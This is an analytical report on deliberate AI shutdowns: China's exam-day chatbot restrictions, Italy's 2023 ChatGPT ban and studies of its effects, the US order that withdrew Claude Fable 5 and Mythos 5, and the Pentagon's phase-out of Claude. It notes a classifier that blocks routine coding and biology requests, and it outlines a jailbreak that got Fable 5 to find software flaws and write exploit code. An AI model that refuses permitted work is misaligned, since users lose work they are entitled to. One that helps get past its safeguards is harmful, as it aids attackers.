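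The companies restricted their AI services again in 2026, this time with public notice. On 26 May, twelve days before the exam, Doubao's customer service told a newspaper that the app would stay open but would stop solving photographed problems. Three days later the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the major platforms would all restrict exam-related features (Asia Business Daily, *AI Also Pauses*, 2026). The restrictions would apply only while exams were in progress, and people could still ask about everyday matters. Homework apps for schoolchildren would also restrict their answers.

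伍 and 霍 (2026), two journalists from *Southern Metropolis Daily*, tested this outside an exam centre in Shenzhen on the first morning and reported the results in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*. At half past eight, before the exam had begun, they sent Doubao a page from a mock paper. On an iPhone, it replied that the feature was closed for fairness and would return after each exam. On a Huawei phone, it said only that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same page. The page came from a mock paper, so the filters were evidently blocking anything that looked like an exam.

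It's unclear whether the state ordered the suspensions. In January, China's education ministry told provinces to crack down on cheating devices and clean up exam-related material online, but its notice contained no instruction for AI companies to suspend anything (教育部, 2026). At a security conference in April, officials called for measures to prevent high-tech cheating, but *Education ministry calls for safe, fair college entrance examination* (Zou, 2026), which covered the conference, doesn't mention AI platforms. *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (申, 2026), a commentary published on a state-run news site, described the suspension as self-discipline by the industry.

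On the other hand, the companies seem to have been expecting instructions. Doubao's representative said in May that official notices hadn't arrived yet, and Baidu said it hadn't received any directive. China's internet regulator and its police ministry both helped convene the April conference. The companies are probably doing what they know the government wants, whether or not anyone put an order in writing, since they compete with each other and yet restricted similar features during the same hours two years running, and the state broadcaster announced it in advance.

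### Warning and coordination

The exam-day suspensions of 2026 were a planned shutdown, though a very small one. Students who wanted homework help could ask before the exam started or wait until it finished. Nobody had that choice on 3 September, when companies could only use backups they had already set up.

Ticong said that software built around one company's model can't switch to another automatically unless engineers have set it up to, and advised organizations to practise working without their main model for a while. Staff should be able to finish the same task with the backup, without asking for new access or rewriting their instructions. This is good advice, but an organization that normally used Claude and had practised switching to ChatGPT would have passed the drill and still been stuck on 3 September. To prepare for a shutdown of several providers, it would have to practise without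 any of them.

Coordination matters for a different reason, which is that the exam suspension would have failed if users could switch to another service. If only Doubao had blocked exam questions, a cheat could have opened Kimi, and ByteDance would have annoyed its users without protecting the exam. An authority would have the same problem if it stopped one company from offering a dangerous capability while its rivals still offered it.

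China's companies managed to coordinate, but under easy conditions. Each gave up a few features for a few hours, and none had much reason to fear losing customers to the others. Many people accepted the purpose, although some asked online why the restrictions were needed when exam security was already so strict. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) quotes the internet-law scholar Xie Yongjiang, who argued that AI could turn even a tiny gap in that security into an enormous one. Still, exam centres ban phones and use signal jammers, so the AI suspension was an extra precaution and didn't have to block every use of AI. A person running a downloaded model on a home computer could have ignored it. Companies facing months without their main product would have far more reason to resist or cheat, and so would their customers.

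Neither stoppage shows much about how people would manage in a long, complete shutdown. The easiest way to deal with a three-hour outage is to do something else until it ends, which wouldn't work for a month. The exam-day suspensions required even less adjustment, because the chatbots still answered ordinary questions and everyone knew when the missing features would return. Iran's internet shutdowns of 2026 were longer and covered every provider, so they put much more pressure on people to find other ways of working.

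A long shutdown of only some providers would also differ because the other providers would have months to install more machines. In an afternoon, they could do little more than ration the machines they already had.

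## Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT on the evening of 31 March 2023 and got it back four weeks later. A privacy regulator had caused the shutdown deliberately. ChatGPT kept running in neighbouring countries, so economists could compare people who had lost the service with similar people who hadn't. They have measured the effects of this shutdown better than those of any other deliberate AI switch-off, including the US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026. But the evidence comes from an early stage of adoption, when ChatGPT was four months old and nobody had reliable figures on how many people used it for work.

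### The order and the return

On 20 March a bug let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four grounds for the order: OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on it, gave out inaccurate information about people, and didn't check users' ages. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it.

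The Garante had restricted the use of data but had not directly ordered a shutdown, and *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* reports that ChatGPT kept working in Italy for most of 31 March. But a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type. That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023). OpenAI then blocked connections from Italian internet addresses and promised refunds to Italians who had bought a subscription in March, as DT Next reported. Only users who followed the news had any warning, and they had a few hours at most.

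The shutdown initially had no end date. The two sides met by video on 5 April, and OpenAI asked the Garante to lift the order. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set nine conditions and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI met the first seven, due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data, let people object to this, correct or delete false information about them, and ask Italian users their age. The other two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, had later deadlines. Chan (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April after OpenAI met the regulator's demands. The Garante's investigation continued.

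These conditions mostly concerned notices, online forms and legal justifications, so OpenAI could meet them in 17 days without building a new model. Less than two weeks into the ban, they also gave users a rough date for ChatGPT's return.

The ban was also narrow. In *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an Italian user pointed out that Microsoft's Bing still worked, and so did the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes lines of code, remained available too.

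### Programmers

All the main studies of the ban use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in the group an event affected, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar group it didn't affect. The result is the effect of the event, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Programmers are easy to study like this because many work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code that keeps a public, timed record of what they do. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. They looked mainly at releases, versions of a program that people can download and install. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a release fell by about 50% on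 the first two working days of the ban, then returned to normal.

That figure is based on very few releases. About 960 of the Italians listed an organization, and on an average day about 2.4% of such users, or 23 people, published a release. Halving that would mean about a dozen fewer releases a day. The 95% margin of error runs from a 9% fall to a 91% fall, and the study found no clear drop in broader measures of activity.

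Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at how people got round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a computer appear to be in another country, and Tor hides a user's location by passing traffic through a chain of other computers. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for VPNs in Italy rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale, then fell back over the next three days. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, was about 9% higher that week. The economists concluded that programmers had probably lost two days finding a way back to ChatGPT. This is plausible, but the search and Tor data cover the whole country, so they can't show what the programmers in the sample did.

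A year later the same economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a rather different conclusion. They now had data on over 36,000 users, had added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Overall output didn't clearly change, but Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for improvements). The chance of closing one on a given day fell by about a third, from a base of 1.4%.

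Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did more without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce anything, after which the effect shrank. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong and that beginners struggled to notice. They cite an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also allow that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

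*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by counting new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. Over four weeks, that adds up to about a quarter of one week's normal output. Among the newest quarter of users, productivity fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no clear drop.

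Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. They reviewed and discussed other people's code as much during the ban as before it, but 9.6% more than before the ban once ChatGPT returned.

The researchers also estimated productivity for each week separately, compared with the last week before the ban:

| Week of the ban | Change in productivity in Italy |
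|---|---|
| 1 | −7.9% |
| 2 | −2.9% |
| 3 | −0.7% |
| 4 | −7.4% |

Only the first week's drop is statistically clear. The fourth week's is borderline and may partly reflect a public holiday that Tuesday. The study adjusts for working days but can't account for people who also took the Monday off. The losses don't appear to have grown steadily, as they might have if work had piled up, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out steady growth.

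### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree most about beginners, who became more productive in one and less productive in the other. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference between the results to the earlier paper's window of a few days, which they consider too short to capture how people develop software. But the largest weekly drop in their own data came in the first week, which includes the days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined, so the short window can't be the whole explanation.

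The studies also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone had produced anything on a given day, so a programmer who went from ten changes a day to five would look the same. Their results were broadly similar when they counted actions instead. Bonabi and colleagues counted actions throughout, which gives a lot of weight to a few very busy accounts. Bonabi and colleagues also used different comparison countries, matched users by their past activity, and defined beginners more narrowly. It's unclear whether these differences explain why one study found a rise and the other a fall, and the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

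Neither study could observe who had stopped using AI. Bonabi and colleagues argue that programmers couldn't have switched to another general chatbot, because Google's Bard didn't reach Europe until July 2023 and Claude not until 2024. They seem to be right about Bard and Claude, which the 2024 paper wrongly describes as available, but they overlook Bing. To check whether programmers had switched to Copilot, they compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. This is what one would expect if Copilot had helped a little, although the gap is small enough to be chance.

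Their check on VPNs is weaker. They repeated the analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people had a VPN so soon, and got similar results. But searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day. If many programmers were still using ChatGPT, all these studies underestimate the effect of losing it.

### Financial analysts and investors

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied 177 analysts who forecast the earnings of 112 Italian companies. About a third of the analysts worked in Italy, judging by their phone numbers. They compared these analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies, so news about a company should have affected both groups. They estimated that during the ban, the analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue any forecast for a company in a given month.

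The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds evidence that the loss of ChatGPT caused the effects. AI-detection software indicated that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban, and the effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing. Forecasts also became less accurate.

Analysts struggled, although the first GitHub paper suggested that programmers had recovered within days. A possible explanation in the 2023 working paper is that many open-source programmers work for themselves or for small firms, whereas companies with strict network security may not let their staff use a VPN. The monthly data can't show whether the analysts were beginning to adapt by the end of April.

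According to the same working paper, Italian companies in industries that stood to use AI heavily lost about 9% of their stock market value during the ban compared with similar European companies. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than large, established ones. The Italian market as a whole didn't react significantly.

The 9% fall is too large to reflect only four weeks' lost work. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have been worried about something longer-lasting, such as stricter regulation of AI, unless other events caused part of the fall. The researchers found no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation. An authority should therefore expect share prices to fall by more than the immediate damage from a shutdown, especially if investors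 think it might happen again.

### Four days without language models

The studies of the ban show how much output changed but very little about what people did instead. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of what people do when they go without language models. Frequent users in South Korea were asked to give them up for four consecutive working days, keep a diary and then sit for an interview. Ten people completed the study: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and an English teacher.

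Participants went back to ordinary search engines, which they now found laborious. Some worried about bothering other people but asked them for help anyway, and two found this more useful than asking a chatbot. One participant stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Preparing materials took the English teacher much longer than expected, so she had to rearrange her schedule or work late. Others put tasks off until the study ended or gave up on them. Participants also described some benefits, including a better understanding of their own work and more pride in it.

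The study was a small planned shutdown. Participants had notice, knew when it would end and could drop out at any time. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study therefore probably missed some of the work that losing ChatGPT would have disrupted most.

### What would be different now

The Italian estimates average over everyone in the sample, including any who had never used ChatGPT. If a fifth of programmers had used it and the entire 6.4% drop came from them, each would have lost 32% of their output. If four fifths had used it and each had lost the same amount, the average drop would have been about 26%. These shares are invented, but they show how a small effect in 2023 could become a large one simply because more people use AI. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Italian Financial Markets*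 describes AI as increasingly widespread in Italian finance, so a ban today would probably affect more analysts too.

Each user would probably also lose more from a ban now. Beginners may have benefited from the 2023 ban because ChatGPT's code was so unreliable, but current models are far better at programming. Some users have also stopped practising the skills they would need without AI. The junior developer in the South Korean study described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

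Shutting down AI agents would cause a kind of disruption that Italy barely experienced. In 2023 a programmer typically asked ChatGPT a question and copied the answer, so losing it meant writing the next piece of code without help. An agent may be halfway through a long task when it stops, leaving its user with unfinished code that nobody has read. Agents and other automated systems also usually use models through an API, and OpenAI's API stayed on during the ban. The studies therefore provide almost no evidence of what would happen to a company whose software stopped working along with the chatbot.

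If Italy banned only ChatGPT today, users could switch to Claude or Gemini. The ban might be less disruptive than in 2023 for people whose employers let them switch.

The effect of a shutdown would also depend on where access was blocked. Italians could use a VPN to reach ChatGPT because it was still running in other countries, but this wouldn't work if the provider had taken the model offline everywhere. A national block might be as easy to get around now as it was then, which would limit the disruption. The Garante could tolerate some continued use because it mainly wanted OpenAI to change its practices. If an authority were trying to stop a dangerous model, however, continued use would be part of the danger.

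## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it worldwide three days later, because the US government had ordered the company to keep foreigners from using it. As in an accidental outage, users had almost no warning and did not know when the service would return. But Anthropic's older models and its competitors' services kept running, so most users could go back to what they had used the week before.

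The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Since April, Anthropic had offered them only to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organizations used the models to find flaws in their own systems before hackers did. They received Mythos 5, while everyone else could use Fable 5, which had smaller AI systems called classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests.

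### The evening of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

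The shutdown took place the next day, a Friday:

| Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that it is revoking access in all regions |
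| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The time of the letter comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The two announcements are in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The other times come from Axios' sources.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source on the company's side told Axios that the government gave no details of the threat when it called at 1 p.m. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. By either account, Anthropic had less than a day's warning. It suspended the models about three and a half hours after the letter arrived, and its customers had at most about an hour's notice, on a Friday night.

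### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

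Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking internet addresses by country, as OpenAI could when it withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user, including its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

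American customers therefore lost a service that the order still allowed them to use. With more time, Anthropic might have been able to check the staff of its larger customers, though checking every user of a public chatbot would have been slow and intrusive. An authority that wants a narrow emergency shutdown would do better to define its scope by something the provider already knows, such as which organization an account belongs to.

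Because the suspension was worldwide, nobody could get round it with a VPN, as Italians had done in 2023.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had previously advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it's hard to justify treating the exchange as a release of the technology. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible, though he said the case for banning all foreign access depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards really were inadequate.

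These doubts didn't slow the shutdown. Anthropic had disputed the danger in calls with officials, but it complied within hours of receiving the letter and didn't wait for a court to test the order. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June, but the controls were withdrawn a week later. A weak legal basis might matter more in a shutdown lasting months, since a court would have time to end it.

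### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed the jailbreak or paused access.

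Officials may also have acted on a suspicion, reported in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos, which might have let it copy the model's abilities. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

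Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few known, minor flaws. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It also said that the letter contained no specific details of the danger, and that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

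Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained.

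If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop people from doing what Amazon's researchers had done. But the tests can't rule out worse jailbreaks. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a broad way around such safeguards. Officials could reasonably have treated even a minor jailbreak within three days of launch as a warning.

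Officials haven't published their assessment, so it's hard to tell whether this was their reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested its original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless officials thought that even safeguards that strong weren't enough for a model this capable.

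### The return and its terms

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 remained off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

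The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. News reports differ on the length of the suspension, from two weeks to three. Counting from the evening of 12 June, Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 or 19 days, more than five times as long as it had been on the market. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

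During the suspension, users had little idea when it would end. On 18 June Herrera and Nolan reported that an Anthropic executive was very confident of having the models back "in the coming days", but it took almost two weeks. Prediction markets put the odds of Fable 5 returning before 1 July at about 70%, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, and it just missed that date. Unlike ChatGPT's users in Italy, Claude's users had no published list of conditions to go by, so a company couldn't easily judge whether to rebuild its software around another model or wait a few days.

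In exchange for the return of its models, Anthropic changed Fable 5 and made promises about future models. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The restored service was less useful to some customers than before. The classifier blocks harmless requests more often, including some routine coding and debugging, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about this and about Fable 5 refusing basic biology questions.

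Anthropic lists four commitments to the government:

- to let officials test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release
- to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Lutnick stated the terms more briefly in his letter of 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on procedures for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported these terms from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters.

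Restarting Fable 5 required both the government's permission and work by Anthropic. Anthropic restored the model to its own services the day after it got permission. The delay came from negotiating and from building safeguards that the government would accept.

### What customers lost

Microsoft's GitHub removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant on the day of the order. Copilot customers could still choose Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, according to GitHub (2026). Amazon's cloud service told its customers that all other models, including Opus 4.8, were unaffected.

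People using a chatbot could pick another model from a menu, but software with Fable 5 built in might stop working. Netlify, a web hosting company, reported that requests to Fable 5 through its system were failing. It marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Fable 5 didn't come back until more than two weeks later, so Netlify must have either dealt with the failed requests in some other way or stopped treating the missing model as an incident.

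Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that might be calling either model, directly or through a supplier. Some software automatically adopts the newest model, so a company might have started using Fable 5 without deciding to. The law firm also warned that companies might first need to test a replacement, or check it against promises to customers and data-handling rules. These checks could keep a service off even though a capable substitute was available immediately.

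Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the main substitute, a little over an hour after announcing the suspension, according to a status history kept by IsDown (2026). People moving over from Fable 5 may have overloaded it. But Claude models had errors on most days that week, and Anthropic gave no cause, so the timing could easily be a coincidence.

Customers could also switch to a rival model such as GPT-5.5, which was still available. There don't seem to be public figures on how many did. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was less help because on 26 June the company limited its release to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. An official had already told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. The order covered only one company, but the reasoning behind it would have applied to any rival model good enough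 to fully replace Mythos 5.

Cybersecurity firms complained most. Within two days, more than a hundred security and technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, had signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to look for flaws and test new defences, and had limited time to prepare before attackers caught up. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media in *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that attackers ignored the policy restrictions defenders had to follow.

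Some people in the industry were less certain. Josh Kamdjou of Sublime Security opposed restricting Mythos at that point but thought later models might be able to do serious harm. The Next Web also mentioned a report that some of the letter's signers had warned in April that Mythos was dangerous.

These complaints are compatible with Anthropic's claim that older models could find the same flaws, because that claim was about what the jailbreak had got out of Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers normally blocked requests to look for security flaws, so security teams would have missed Mythos 5 much more, and only the organizations in Glasswing had access to it. Their loss was probably real, but the complaints were mostly predictions, without a count of flaws missed or attacks that got through.

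### Withdrawing a model after three days

Two days after the order, Kohli (2026) wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that businesses around the world had built their workflows on a model that disappeared overnight. This seems exaggerated. A business that started using Fable 5 on launch day had it for a little over three days before it went offline, and some large companies hadn't started at all. Microsoft had stopped its employees from using it in Copilot on 10 June over concerns about data retention (Newsquawk, *Microsoft (MSFT) has restricted employees from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but this presumably counts everyone who could have used it.

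Most customers therefore lost the difference in value between Fable 5 and the model they had been using on 8 June. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company does work worth 100 a day with Opus 4.8 and 110 with Fable 5. If it goes back to Opus 4.8, it loses 10 a day, or 180 over 18 days. If it had lost every AI model and had no fallback, it would have lost 1,980, eleven times as much.

After a year, the company would find it harder to go back to the older model. It might have taken on work that only the newer model could do, and stopped checking whether its software still worked with the older one. Anthropic might also have retired the older model. The June suspension provides hardly any evidence about how much disruption withdrawing a model at that stage would cause. The closest case is that of the Glasswing members who had been using earlier Mythos models since April, but they had had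 only two months to become dependent.

An authority that acts soon after a release can therefore avoid much of the damage people expect from a shutdown. This is a reason to test models before release or in their first few days. The advantage is lost if the danger only becomes apparent once the model is part of everyday work.

On 23 June, during the suspension, an accidental failure caused several Claude models to return errors. It affected the chatbot, the coding tool and the service that other companies' software uses, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Anthropic had a fix on the way the same day. A business that used Opus 4.8 but had never used Fable 5 would have noticed this failure much more than the government's order, even though the order lasted far longer.

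The suspension is much stronger evidence about whether a government can make a company switch off a model at all. Anthropic thought the order was wrong, stood to lose money and was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, yet it withdrew its best models worldwide within hours. It could do this because customers used the models over the internet and didn't have copies of the weights. Cloud companies that offered the models cut off access when Anthropic asked. If Anthropic had let people download the weights, the order couldn't have stopped them from running their own copies.

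Pressure to reverse the decision built quickly, even though little depended on the models. Besides the executives' letter, members of Congress sent Lutnick questions on 18 June about his new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. The government also had its own reason to settle, because Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. An authority withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would face the same pressure, as well as complaints from people who couldn't do their jobs without it.

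## The Pentagon's six-month removal of Claude

In February 2026 the US government told the Pentagon to phase out Anthropic's models. The military had about six months to prepare for losing Claude, which kept working in the meantime, whereas customers had at most about an hour's notice before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. The phase-out is the closest real example of a planned AI shutdown, although it covered only one provider and one very large customer, and rival companies were ready to take over.

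### The dispute and the order

Anthropic's contracts banned the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon said it did not intend to carry out mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions, but it wouldn't let a supplier restrict what it could lawfully do.

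On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon and similar agencies had six months to do so (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). The military was soon using Claude in a war with Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was a priority not to deprive troops of important tools during major combat (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

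Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, the first time the government had done this to an American company. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had to stop using the products in their Pentagon work by the same deadline.

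Davies told officials to prioritise removing Claude from systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that she could allow some users to keep Claude beyond the deadline, but only for critical work with no viable alternative. She presumably put the most important systems first because a fault or an attack there could do the most harm. If she had only wanted to limit disruption, she would probably have left them until last. An authority phasing out a dangerous AI model would have the same difficulty, because people might need the model most in the places where it was most dangerous, such as hospitals and power grids.

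The government was worried about a sudden shutdown. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realized how much they relied on Anthropic and that they could lose access, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). A government lawyer later told a court that Anthropic might add a kill switch to Claude if it disapproved of how the military was using it, but he couldn't confirm that the company was able to do so, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. One reason for the planned shutdown was therefore to avoid an emergency shutdown outside the Pentagon's control.

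### How much warning people had

The deadline moved twice. Six months from Trump's announcement would have ended on 27 August, and 180 days from Davies's first memo would have ended on 2 September. Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk, perhaps because the company was challenging that description in court.

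Orders also took a long time to travel down the hierarchy. The Air Force's own order was less than a page long, but the service didn't issue it until seven weeks after Davies's second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors seven weeks after that, and set an earlier deadline to leave time for paperwork:

| Notice | Date | Deadline | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 29 September | 180 |
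| Air Force order | 21 May | 29 September | 131 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's letter to contractors | 9 July | 1 September | 54 |

The laboratory also wanted contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August, which left them 23 days. Some contractors had received an earlier notice, and anyone who followed the news had known about the ban since February. But the scope of the ban had changed since then. Hegseth first said that companies doing business with the military couldn't have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, "effective immediately". The Pentagon later narrowed this to work on defence contracts. A contractor that started preparing in March might have spent money removing Claude from work that the ban didn't cover.

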